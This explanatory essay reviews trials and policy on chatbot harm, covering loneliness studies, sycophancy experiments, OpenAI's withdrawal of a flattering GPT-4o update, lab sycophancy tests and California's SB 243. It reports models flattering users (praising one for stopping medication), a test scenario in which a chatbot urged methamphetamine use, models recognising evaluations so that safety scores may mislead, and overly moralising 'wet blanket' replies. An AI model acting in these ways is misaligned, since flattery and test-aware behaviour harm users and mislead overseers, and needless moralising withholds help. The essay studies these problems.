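If a man's partner moves out in the second week of a trial, he may be lonelier by the end of the month and have spent his evenings talking to ChatGPT because the flat is empty. His data would look the same as those of someone ChatGPT made lonely, although his loneliness came first. Adjusting for his loneliness on the first day doesn't help, because the break-up came later. A single event can also cause both the loneliness and the chatbot use. Someone who loses a job, for example, has fewer colleagues to talk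 to and more free time for a chatbot.

Heavy use may still do harm. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to chat for either five or forty minutes a day. The existing trial provides some weak evidence. Among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most, the most common condition was the engaging voice with no set subject. If that condition encouraged heavy use, and heavy use caused loneliness, people assigned to it should have ended up lonelier. The researchers detected no such difference, but most people stuck to the minimum, so the effect on the group's average could easily have been too small to detect.

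Loneliness also fell slightly over the month across all participants. This is equally weak evidence that ChatGPT helps, because there was no group without a chatbot. People might have felt less lonely anyway as the season changed, or because the study gave them something to do every day.

Some reports blurred these distinctions. DeepLearning.AI's article *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds* states in its subtitle that ChatGPT "may ease loneliness but increase dependence". Its text is more careful, describing associations and mentioning the missing control group, but many people read only headlines. In MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, Fang warned against concluding that more use will necessarily have bad consequences.

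### When people choose the AI themselves

The assigned topics did affect whom participants said they would want to talk to about personal issues, which was not one of the four main outcomes. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report this in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, using answers the same 981 people had given on the first and last days. Participants could pick both a chatbot and a human.

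| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, day 1 | Day 28 | Would choose a human, day 1 | Day 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| No set subject | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Practical | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

Personal topics tripled the odds of choosing AI at the end compared with practical ones (interval 2.1 to 4.4 times), after adjusting for the first answer. This was one of seven situations in the questionnaire, but the result is strong enough to survive a correction for testing all seven. The fall in choosing a human is less secure, because a Bonferroni correction would raise its p-value from 0.01 to 0.07.

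Random assignment should have made the groups similar on day 1, but the first column of figures shows that 31.6% of the personal group already favoured AI, against 20.2% of the practical group. Chance would produce a gap that large between two groups of this size only about once in a thousand times. It may still be luck, or people who disliked the idea of confiding in a machine may have been more likely to quit when the researchers told them to do it daily, leaving them out of the table. If so, the people who remained in the personal group may also have been unusually easy to win over, and adjusting for their first answer would not fully correct for that.

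Shi and colleagues also ran two experiments that show why assigned use may be a poor guide to chosen use. They asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. In the final sample of 944 people, those who had wanted the AI were 1.2 points more satisfied with it than with a human on a seven-point scale, and found it 0.7 points more empathic. Those who had wanted a human were about half a point more satisfied with the AI than with a human, but did not find it significantly more empathic or enjoyable. Another AI model rated the chatbot's messages as equally empathic for both groups.

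The human listeners were strangers who typed about 15 words per message, compared with 57 for the AI, so the study did not test the AI against anything like a good friend. The researchers also did not randomly decide who got a choice. People who want to confide in an AI differ in many ways from people who don't, and any of these differences could explain why they liked it more. Whatever the reason, the result matters for the longer trials by Kirk and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues, where most participants had not gone looking for a chatbot to confide in. The average effect on them may be quite different from the effect on someone who chooses to open a companion app every night.

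Even an unwanted chat influenced what people said they would do next. Afterwards, 70% of those assigned to the AI said they would choose an AI over a human stranger for their next emotional conversation, compared with 46% of those assigned to a human. The researchers asked minutes after the chat, so the experiments don't show how long this preference lasts.

### Three weeks with a flattering chatbot

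Neither four-week trial was designed to test sycophancy, though Kirk and colleagues found that their warmer models were also more sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) tested it directly in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in total. The team includes Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, the *Science* paper's first two authors, and Ibrahim co-wrote the survey of experts on what counts as sycophancy. The work therefore extends the *Science* experiments but is not an independent check on them.

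Three of the studies involved at most one conversation. People said they wanted understanding and validation more from friends and family than from AI, yet a sycophantic chatbot gave more of both than a neutral one (d = 0.54 and 0.73). In a study of 592 people, those who had just used the sycophantic chatbot expected that a friend or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them (d = 0.18, p = 0.03). They also felt less need to discuss the matter further (d = 0.26).

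The three-week study had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers assigned them to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, choosing from prompts about questionable decisions such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

The neutral chatbot improves on the *Science* experiments, in which the alternative always blamed the user. The researchers had GPT-4o write an ordinary reply, then used a second pass to remove any validation. The resulting chatbot is more detached than an ordinary product, so a company that made its chatbot less sycophantic could expect only part of the differences below.

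| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral (d) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the chatbot over close others for advice (primary) | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Feeling understood by other people (primary) | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility (primary) | 0.01 | 0.861 |
| Rating oneself above the average person (primary) | 0.06 | 0.263 |
| Satisfaction with social interactions (exploratory) | −0.20 | 0.022 |
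| Time spent with others | −0.03 | 0.719 |

One of the four primary outcomes showed an effect. People with the sycophantic chatbot still leaned towards friends and family for advice, but by 0.37 points less on a seven-point scale than people with the neutral one. The paper's title says that human interaction became less satisfying, a finding from a measure the researchers had registered as exploratory. Average satisfaction was 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, so both were fairly satisfied.

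These effects are close to the smallest the study could reliably detect, which was a d of about 0.21 with roughly 340 people per group. If the true effects were only 0.1, the statistically significant estimates from a study this size would average about 0.2, which is what Ibrahim and colleagues reported. Weekly ratings make the study somewhat more precise than this calculation assumes, but 0.2 is still better treated as a high estimate. The researchers also departed from their plan by using a simpler statistical model that did not let each person's trend differ, which can make trends over time look more certain than they are.

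Most of the effects didn't build up over the three weeks, although the paper's title contains the words "over time". The shift towards the chatbot as a source of advice appeared early and stayed about the same. Of the ratings people gave after each session, only feeling understood by the AI increased. The study is therefore good evidence that the shift persists while people keep using the chatbot, but it doesn't show that the shift grows or what happens after they stop.

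The new results give the central claim of the *Science* paper less support than one might expect. People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than people who used the neutral one. In another study, of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. These measures differ from those in the *Science* experiments, but the pattern is what one would expect if much of the earlier difference came from the disapproving chatbot.

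The three weeks also did not produce the inflated self-image that Rathje and colleagues found after conversations about politics. The study suggests a different kind of harm, in which people's judgement stays much the same but their friends start to seem like hard work compared with the chatbot. This is plausible and worth testing again, but so far the evidence is two small effects from one trial, and people spent as much time with others as before.

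In the last of the five studies, 500 people tried all three chatbots for three turns each, and 55% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference, probably because they compared the sycophantic chatbot with an ordinary one that was already agreeable.

### Dropout, extra outcomes and changing models

The main weakness of long trials compared with short ones is attrition, the loss of participants during a study. If a chatbot leaves 10 out of 100 people badly distressed and 8 of those 10 stop answering the surveys, only 2 of the 92 people who finish are distressed, and the data miss most of the harm.

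The trials differ greatly in how many participants they kept. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 91% of those who had at least one conversation reached the end. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 84% of people with a chatbot completed all 12 sessions. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 1,911 completed the first survey and 981 remained in the analysis. They excluded 644 people for missing daily tasks and 113 for using the chatbot too little or not at all. These rules were preregistered and make sense for studying people who actually used ChatGPT, but they also remove anyone who found it unpleasant and stopped. The researchers dropped another 29 people who had a voice chatbot but typed to it, which could only affect the voice groups.

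Equal dropout across groups is reassuring, but the groups can still come to differ. For example, flattery may drive away sceptics while criticism drives away an equal number of sensitive people. Ibrahim and colleagues allowed for missing answers with a standard method that assumes the recorded data can account for who went missing. In the example of the distressed users, this assumption would fail if they became distressed after their last survey.

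Long trials also produce many outcomes, because researchers can ask dozens of questions every week and then analyse the averages, trends and final scores. Kirk and colleagues corrected most of their p-values to limit the share of false positives among their significant results, which is sensible with so many tests. But a correction can't cover analyses that other people later run on the same participants, as Shi and colleagues did with the ChatGPT trial. Such work can be valuable, but readers should treat it as a new analysis of existing data, not as a second trial.

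The chatbot may change during a trial. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by running their own copy of an open-weight model. Ibrahim and colleagues used a fixed version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which was over a year old when their experiments began in January 2026. Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT accounts, which is more realistic but means the company can change the product mid-trial. If an update reaches every group at once, comparisons between groups remain fair, but a change from week two to week three could come from the update instead of from habituation. Using a fixed version avoids that problem, but customers may no longer use the version being tested.

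### Rare and severe harm

The people in these trials were adults from online research panels who were well enough to complete surveys for weeks. A sample can match the census in age, gender and ethnicity and still include almost nobody in a psychotic or suicidal crisis. The British trials and the US studies of adults included no teenagers. In the ChatGPT trial, 71% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that sycophancy had stronger effects on people with weaker social networks, but that result concerns ordinary variation in a general sample. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerable users may be seriously harmed in ways their trial could not detect.

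A trial can be too small to detect rare harms even if vulnerable people take part. Suppose one user in 10,000 has a breakdown in a given month. A month-long trial with 2,000 people would have an 18% chance of including at least one case. If a chatbot doubled the risk, showing this with 80% power would take about 235,000 people per group. Yet ChatGPT had over 400 million weekly users in early 2025, according to Phang and colleagues, and at the same rate more than 40,000 of them would have a breakdown each month. Researchers also couldn't ethically watch a participant deteriorate for the sake of the data. Kirk and colleagues gave people a button to report harm and end the session, and such safeguards make severe outcomes even less likely to appear.

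Other kinds of evidence suit these harms better. A case report, in which a clinician describes one patient in detail, can show that a harm is possible and in what order events happened, such as whether a delusion began before or after the long nights with the chatbot. Some of the worst cases have also led to lawsuits. But a collection of cases doesn't show how common the harm is, because nobody counts the similar users who stayed well, and one patient's history can rarely establish whether the chatbot was the cause.

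Usage data can help with the counting. Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to find emotional cues, such as seeking support or expressing affection, without any person reading them. They then looked closely at about 6,000 English-speaking heavy users of the voice mode. For most cues, the majority of these users showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if ever. The top tenth showed the cues regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this group.

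However, a conversation can be emotional without being harmful, and the classifiers sometimes make mistakes. Some heavy users showed more of these cues over the months, and the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something in the users' lives was the cause. A company could learn more by giving a new model to a random half of its users and comparing the rate of apparent crises in the two halves. Phang and colleagues argue that people should be told about experiments on their emotional well-being and agree to take part, but such an experiment would again include only volunteers. Routine monitoring before and after each update avoids experimenting on anyone and covers people who would never join a trial. A sudden jump in crisis conversations after an update would be a strong reason to investigate, although a holiday or a frightening week in the news could also produce one.

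## What a company and lawmakers acted on

Companies and governments rarely wait for weeks-long trials before acting. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update four days after starting to release it, and California passed a law on companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Experiments measuring harm to users played almost no part in either decision.

### The GPT-4o update

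OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong with the model, which flattered people and agreed with them far too readily. That night staff changed the system prompt, the instructions that steer a model in every conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of the company's two accounts of the episode.

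The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

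Before the release, the company had evidence from four sources.

| Source | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus replies on subjects such as suicide and health | Not reported separately |
| A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
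| Expert testers | How the model came across in conversation | Some felt it was slightly off |

None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The expert testers did not name sycophancy either, and some worried more about tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

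One case in which testers turned out to be right is weak evidence for trusting testers over numbers. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and it does not report how often testers doubted the ones that turned out well. If they doubted most of them, their doubts about this one were little sign of a problem. Still, a vague worry is a good reason to read a few hundred more conversations, which would probably have exposed the problem.

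The evidence for the reversal was informal too. OpenAI mentions two days of early usage, internal signals and user feedback, but gives no figures. In its first account, the company warns that sycophantic conversations can "cause distress" but cites no study. Reading the replies was enough to establish that the model was faulty, because OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Neither account includes an estimate of how many people, if any, the update harmed.

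### What the A/B tests could measure

An A/B test randomly gives some users a new version of a product and the others the old one. This avoids several weaknesses of the experiments covered earlier. People bring their own problems, most of them aren't trying to please a researcher, and the test compares the new version with the existing product, which is the comparison a company needs. The samples can also be very large. OpenAI calls its tests small and gives no number, but even 0.1% of 500 million weekly users would be 500,000 people.

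Suppose a company splits 500,000 people evenly between two versions and asks each person to rate one reply. If 60% approve of the old version and 62% of the new one, the company has measured the difference in approval very precisely, with a 95% interval of 1.7 to 2.3 percentage points.

If the new version also encouraged one user in 1,000 to do something they would badly regret, such as stopping a medicine they need, the test would include 250 of these people. Many would probably press thumbs-up because they got the answer they wanted. Even if all 250 pressed thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the company would still see a clear gain. A test with ten times as many people would measure that gain more precisely, but it would also miss ten times as many of these cases.

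Usage figures have a similar problem, because a rise in the number of messages may mean that the chatbot has become more helpful or that people are starting to depend on it.

In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use changes over time. That fits Kirk and colleagues' trial, in which the appeal of warm chatbots faded over a month. But this update had been out only about three days when OpenAI decided it was a problem, so users had little time to tire of it. Perhaps the full user base ran into situations the small test had missed, or a vocal minority complained while most people still approved. It is hard to tell, because OpenAI published no approval ratings from after the release.

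The A/B results are also weak evidence that people want more flattery. The update included fresher data and changes to memory, and users may have liked it for those reasons. Conlon and Schwardmann, who changed only the sycophancy, found no preference for the more flattering chatbot.

Afterwards OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, similar to the pre-release audits that Cheng and colleagues later called for. It also committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B tests look good. The second promise is probably more valuable, because it lets staff stop a release without first proving that it harms people.

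### How laboratories test for sycophancy now

Tests of this kind have improved since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which the simulated user is deliberately difficult. The score is the share of the model's messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all three subjects. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

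Testing long conversations clearly improves on testing single replies, since some problems appear only after many exchanges. But tests with simulated users can't show whether a real user would have become more dependent. The grading is often automated too. In earlier tests of emotional reliance in GPT-5, for example, OpenAI used language models to judge whether each reply broke its rules.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In a simulation based on OpenAI employees' coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If something similar happens in simulated emotional conversations, the scores could make the model look safer than it is.

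Anthropic watches for overcorrection. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that sycophancy was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, while "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. Measuring both is sensible because it avoids rewarding a model that finds fault with everyone. The scores don't show whether users are better off overall, because that depends on how much each kind of reply affects them. Anthropic's user-wellbeing tests for Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise assess how the model handles requests.

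All of these tests measure what a model writes, so they are suitable for catching another update like the one of April 2025, but they cannot show how much flattery it takes to harm someone.

### The evidence cited for SB 243

California's SB 243 places duties on anyone who operates a companion chatbot in the state. The Senate passed an early version by 28 votes to 5, the Assembly passed an amended one by 59 to 1, and the governor approved it on 13 October 2025. The enacted text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has no findings section, so the best record of the evidence behind the law is the analyses that legislative staff wrote for hearings and votes.

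The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) states that "many studies and reports point to the addictive nature of these chatbots". It mostly quotes other kinds of material, including an essay from *MIT Technology Review*, OpenAI's own report on GPT-4o, and press accounts of two teenagers, one of whom died by suicide and one of whom began to harm himself. The essay refers to an analysis of a million ChatGPT logs, but this covered what people use chatbots for, not whether it harms them. OpenAI's report describes testers who talked to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and calls for more research.

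The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Companion chatbots* (2025) has a section on the dangers of sycophancy. Its most alarming example is a chatbot that urged a recovering addict named Pedro to take methamphetamine to get through a week of work. Researchers invented Pedro for a test scenario, so the example shows what a model can write.

The committee then cites GPT-4o's reply to a user who reported stopping their medication, "I am so proud of you," and presents such incidents as part of a growing body of evidence that chatbots can affect mental health. OpenAI had published no measurements of the update's effect on anyone's mental health, so lawmakers were partly relying on a decision to withdraw it that OpenAI had made without a user study. A week later, the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) went further, stating that the reply about medication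 had prompted the withdrawal, which neither of OpenAI's accounts mentions.

Research on people appears only in passing. The privacy committee took two findings from an article in Scientific American. One was that about 12% of users had turned to companion chatbots because of loneliness. The other came from what the committee calls a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users, in which the few who used it as a companion reported more loneliness and less social contact. That survey may be the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. Either way, those users may have been lonely before they started using ChatGPT as a companion. The committee also cites a consumer-research article for the claim that even a bot that takes coffee orders can create an emotional connection.

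Supporters of the bill had better figures on how many teenagers use AI companions and how often. Government Technology reported that 72% of the 1,060 teenagers surveyed by the advocacy group Common Sense Media had used one, and 52% did so at least a few times a month. These figures help in judging how urgent a possible harm is, but they are not evidence that the harm occurs.

The argument relied mostly on individual cases. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's "growing body of evidence" of harm consists of the cases of a boy in Florida, a man in Belgium and a teenager in Texas. In September the California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor, added the case of a Californian teenager who had used ChatGPT. Much of this came from lawsuits and newspaper reports, so the chatbot's role was often only alleged. Lawsuits are also about whether a company is responsible for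 a particular death, whereas experiments measure a chatbot's average effect on children, so neither finding would prove the other.

Even so, a few well-documented cases can answer one of the questions the privacy committee faced, which was whether general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT are capable of fostering relationships that could harm people. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted these chatbots left out of the law, and the committee replied that this capability was what mattered.

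### What reached the statute

| Proposal in July 2025 | Main support in the analyses | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging more use | Claims about addiction, and chatbots that send messages such as "I miss you" | Dropped |
| Regular independent audits | Companies should not assess themselves | Dropped |
| A protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, with referral to a crisis service | Individual cases of suicide and self-harm | Kept |
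| Reminders every three hours that the chatbot is artificial | Cases of people deceived by or attached to chatbots | Kept only for users known to be minors |
| Annual reports on suicidal thoughts detected among users | The need for public data | Narrowed, and delayed until July 2027 |

Lawmakers also required reasonable measures against sexual images and sexual encouragement aimed at users known to be minors. The lawsuit over the Florida boy's death had described highly sexualised conversations. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025), the Assembly's amendments "significantly narrow" the bill. The Tech Oversight Project withdrew its support because of them.

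The proposed limits on encouraging more use depended heavily on a claim about ordinary users, which user studies can test. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that it was "not clear" that chatbot addiction was serious enough to justify restricting speech for everyone, including adults. Weak evidence, industry opposition or fear of a constitutional challenge may have helped defeat the proposal, but the floor analyses do not explain why it was dropped. The final law does not mention sycophancy.

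The deaths gave lawmakers a reason to act on the crisis protocol, but they are not evidence that a referral message works. The Senate Judiciary and Assembly privacy committees cite no study of whether it does, and neither do the two floor analyses.

The three-hour reminder has less evidence to support it. The privacy committee itself reports that the average user of Character.ai, a leading companion service, spends around two hours a day on it. Someone who spent those two hours in one sitting would not see the reminder. It could still reach the heaviest users, who may be the ones most at risk.

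The law's reporting rules will do little to fill the gaps. Operators must use "evidence-based methods" to measure suicidal thoughts, but their annual reports will contain only the number of crisis referrals they issued and descriptions of their protocols. Referrals could rise because of more distress, better detection or more users, and the reports will not include the number of users.

Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, returned to the subject in 2026 with two more bills. SB 300, which the Senate Judiciary Committee considered in January, aimed to strengthen SB 243. SB 1119, which concerned children's safety, passed the Senate 39 to 0 and reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July.

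### The cost of being wrong

Withdrawing an update is about the least disruptive remedy a company has. If OpenAI had been wrong to withdraw the new GPT-4o, users would have gone without some improvements for a while, and the company could have released it again. Leaving the model in place during a proper study would have exposed hundreds of millions of people to it. Because waiting risked much more harm than withdrawing the update, a few days of bad conversations were enough evidence to act on. The same reasoning applied before the launch, when a delay would also have done little harm.

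SB 243 is harder to undo. It covers every operator in the state, and anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. But most of the duties left in the final law are light. The crisis protocol is meant to prevent deaths, and an unnecessary message takes a user only a few seconds to read. The state's public health department expects to handle the reports with its existing staff.

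Lawmakers also could not have waited for a trial, which would need hundreds of thousands of people to measure harms this rare, as calculated earlier. It was therefore reasonable to act on individual cases and require a crisis protocol, but the state should now find out whether the referrals help.

The dropped limit on encouraging more use would have needed stronger evidence because it would have changed how chatbots talk to every adult in California, most of whom are in no danger, for a benefit nobody had measured. Ordinary users are also the people trials can study well. Lawmakers who want to revive the idea have more evidence than they did in 2025. For instance, Ibrahim and colleagues began their experiments on sycophantic chatbots three months after the governor approved SB 243.

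## What evidence to require before changing training or policy

The decisions about GPT-4o and SB 243 were based mostly on individual conversations and cases. As user studies start to influence such decisions more, companies and lawmakers will have to judge how much one significant result should change their minds.

### How far one result should shift belief

Suppose researchers test 400 claims that some chatbot behaviour harms users, and that 100 of the claims are true. The prior odds, meaning the odds before anyone collects data, are then 1 to 3. At the 5% threshold, 15 of the 300 false claims give a significant result by chance. If the studies have 11% power, as with 25 people per group and a true effect of d = 0.2, so do 11 of the 100 true claims. Only 11 of the 26 significant results are then right, or 42%. With 80% power, 80 true claims pass alongside the same 15 false ones, and 84%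 of the significant results are right. In general,

odds after a significant result = prior odds × power / false-positive rate

The weak study still moved the probability from 25% to 42%, so ignoring it would be a mistake.

The prior odds are the least certain input. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues cite an analysis of one large replication project which estimated, under certain assumptions about power, that about 25% of hypotheses in cognitive psychology and 10% in social psychology were true. The 44% success rate of Registered Reports suggests a share closer to half. At even odds, the two results above become 69% and 94%. The odds should also depend on the claim. They should be higher for the claim that flattery makes people surer of themselves, which was always likely, than for the much less obvious claim that it makes their friends seem like hard work.

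The calculation also assumes that each harm is either zero or exactly the stated size, and it counts significant results in either direction. Counting only results that point towards harm would halve the false alarms expected by chance and raise the figures to 58% and 91%.

Selective reporting weakens the evidence more than any of this. Suppose each team measures five unrelated outcomes, the harm, if real, would affect only one of them, and the paper reports whichever outcome reaches significance. After a significant finding from the study with 11% power, the claim of harm has a 29% chance of being true, barely more than before the study. Even with 80% power, the chance is only 55%.

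One remedy is a stricter significance threshold. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments on how AI affects people, recommends p < 0.005 for new claims. With 80% power at that threshold, 98% of the significant results in the example would be correct. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 would then take about 666 people per group, instead of 392 at p < 0.05. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 when there is no better estimate, which seems too optimistic for sycophancy. A study planned for 0.3 would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, the size Ibrahim and colleagues reported after three weeks.

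A 42% chance that a harm is real is more than enough to justify a cheap follow-up study, but nowhere near enough to justify a law. People who disagree about how much evidence to require are often thinking of different decisions.

### Disbelief until others repeat the result

Collins recommends a "default of disbelief" towards experiments on people and AI, which means changing one's beliefs only slightly after a striking new result and waiting for independent, preregistered replications before trusting it. Collins read hundreds of these papers and found open data for fewer than 10%. About 20% of the authors Collins emailed sent their materials within a day, but most never replied.

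Waiting for a replication makes sense because either outcome would be more informative than the original result. If a study with 11% power has raised the probability that an effect is real to 42%, a significant replication with 80% power raises it to 92%, and a failed one lowers it to 13%.

The replication may never happen. Collins expects few replications in this field because rebuilding another team's software costs too much, and relies on practitioners to discard whatever fails in their own A/B tests. That works for ideas meant to improve a product, but not for harmful behaviour that users enjoy, as OpenAI's favourable tests of the flattering GPT-4o showed. A finding of harm that is disbelieved until it is replicated could therefore be disbelieved permanently, and if it is true, users would go on being harmed.

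This objection is weaker for sycophancy than for most HCI research. Researchers can make a flattering chatbot by giving an existing model little more than a paragraph of instructions, so other teams can repeat these experiments fairly cheaply. A company that doubts a finding about its own kind of product can usually test it.

### Acting while the evidence is thin

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, worry more about waiting too long. They argue that the evidence on AI is skewed because companies disclose selectively, subtle social effects are hard to measure, and the industry employs or funds many of the researchers. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests also used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper quotes three such calls with the subject blanked out (tobacco in 1965, climate in 1990 and AI in 2024), and they are hard to tell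 apart. The warning is fair, but people who really do lack evidence would use much the same words.

Casper and colleagues' main proposal relies on distinguishing two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how developers go about it, like a requirement for nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that limited evidence can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Their 15 suggestions include independent risk assessments, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. For sycophancy, a duty to publish test results would be a process rule, and a cap on how often a model may agree with users would be a substantive one.

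However, process rules can do harm or produce little useful information. Once regulators publish a sycophancy score, companies will train for it, and a badly designed score can reward models that blame everybody. Some reports, such as SB 243's counts of crisis referrals, will be very hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues answer the complaint that such rules are burdensome by pointing out that the largest developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. Neither the burden nor the poor information is a reason to go without reports, and the sensible way to get better information is to write better reporting rules.

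Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias make a related proposal in *Science*, summarised by the University of Cambridge. Under their system of "minimum viable evidence", panels of experts or members of the public would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to start testing remedies. Less evidence would be required if a company obstructs outside research and conceals its own safety testing. Without a rule like this, a company can benefit from withholding data and then complaining that the evidence is weak.

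### Grading evidence by what it is for

A third approach is to judge whether the evidence is good enough for a particular use. IJzerman, Lewis and colleagues (2020) proposed a scale for this in *Use caution when applying behavioural science to policy*, written early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when psychologists were offering governments a lot of advice. They based it on the nine-point scale NASA uses to rate new technology before trusting it in flight. A systematic review of existing studies reaches level 3 at most, and advice at that level is an educated guess. Pilot estimates come at level 6. Scientists can speak with confidence from level 7, after testing a finding in settings like those where people will apply it.

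The head of a team that does behavioural research for governments replied in *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19* that NASA can postpone a launch, but a government in a crisis has to act. Policy also depends on values and attitudes to risk, which no scale of evidence can settle. Białek, Kowal and colleagues added, in *Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets*, that the alternative to weak evidence is often a politician's intuition. They also argued that failed interventions rarely backfire, citing a set of replications in which significant results agreed with the original 25 times as often as they contradicted it. The large replication project in *Nature* had only about five successes for every reversal.

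These arguments are good ones for a pandemic, but they apply less well to retraining a chatbot, because a company can often run a trial first. IJzerman and colleagues want scientists to tell policymakers when evidence is level 3, but they don't forbid acting on it.

GRADE, a system used in medicine, allows for urgency by keeping the certainty of the evidence separate from the strength of the recommendation. More than 110 guideline organisations endorse it, according to *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline*. Randomised trials start with a high certainty rating and observational studies with a low one. Reviewers then consider bias, imprecision, inconsistent results, publication bias and indirectness, where the evidence is about different people or treatments from the ones that matter. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) covers policy decisions as well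 as medical recommendations.

Panels should not normally make a strong recommendation on weak evidence, but GRADE recognises five exceptions, including a possible catastrophe. For example, testosterone probably improves life for men who lack it, but an American medical society recommended against giving it to patients with prostate cancer because weak evidence suggests it may help the cancer spread.

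Exceptions like this are easy to overuse. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (*Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, 2023) examined eight Irish clinical guidelines and found that 64% of the strong recommendations rested on weak evidence or no studies. Most of the strong recommendations with weak evidence fitted one of the exceptions, and half the guidelines dealt with emergencies, but none of the guidelines specified which exception it was using.

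GRADE's practice of starting randomised trials at "high" certainty can cause problems too. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, point out that reviews of social media give priority to randomised trials, whose results tend to be small, conflicting or null, and often conclude that concerns are overstated. The same could happen with chatbots. A trial in healthy adults is weak evidence about the effects on a teenager in crisis, so a GRADE panel should mark it down for indirectness.

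### Small effects and large populations

Each of these approaches requires deciding how small a harm is worth acting on. Suppose scores on a measure of overconfidence follow a normal distribution, and 5% of people are beyond the point where it causes them serious trouble. If a chatbot raises everyone's score by d = 0.1, that share rises to about 6.1%. Among a billion users, that is roughly 11 million more people in serious trouble. A study would need about 1,570 people per group to detect an effect of this size.

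This argument is a strong reason not to dismiss small effects, but it assumes a lot. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues object that people who make it often assume that a laboratory effect will carry over to ordinary life, that it will add up with repeated exposure, and that the extremes of the distribution follow the bell curve. The calculation above also assumes that everyone shifts equally. If one person in ten shifts by a full standard deviation and the rest don't move, the average shift is still 0.1 standard deviations, but the share in trouble rises to 7.1%, or 21 million more people. If the people near the danger line don't move, the increase could be zero. Researchers could avoid these assumptions by counting the people beyond the line directly, but they would need about 6,600 people per group.

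The argument also applies to remedies. If a less agreeable chatbot makes everyone slightly more reluctant to ask for help, that could also push 11 million people past a different threshold.

### Testing the remedy

Proof that flattery harms people would not show that a chatbot that agrees less is better for them. Retraining could remove deserved encouragement or teach the model to find fault. The retrained model could also keep presenting the one-sided facts that hardened opinions in Rathje and colleagues' experiment.

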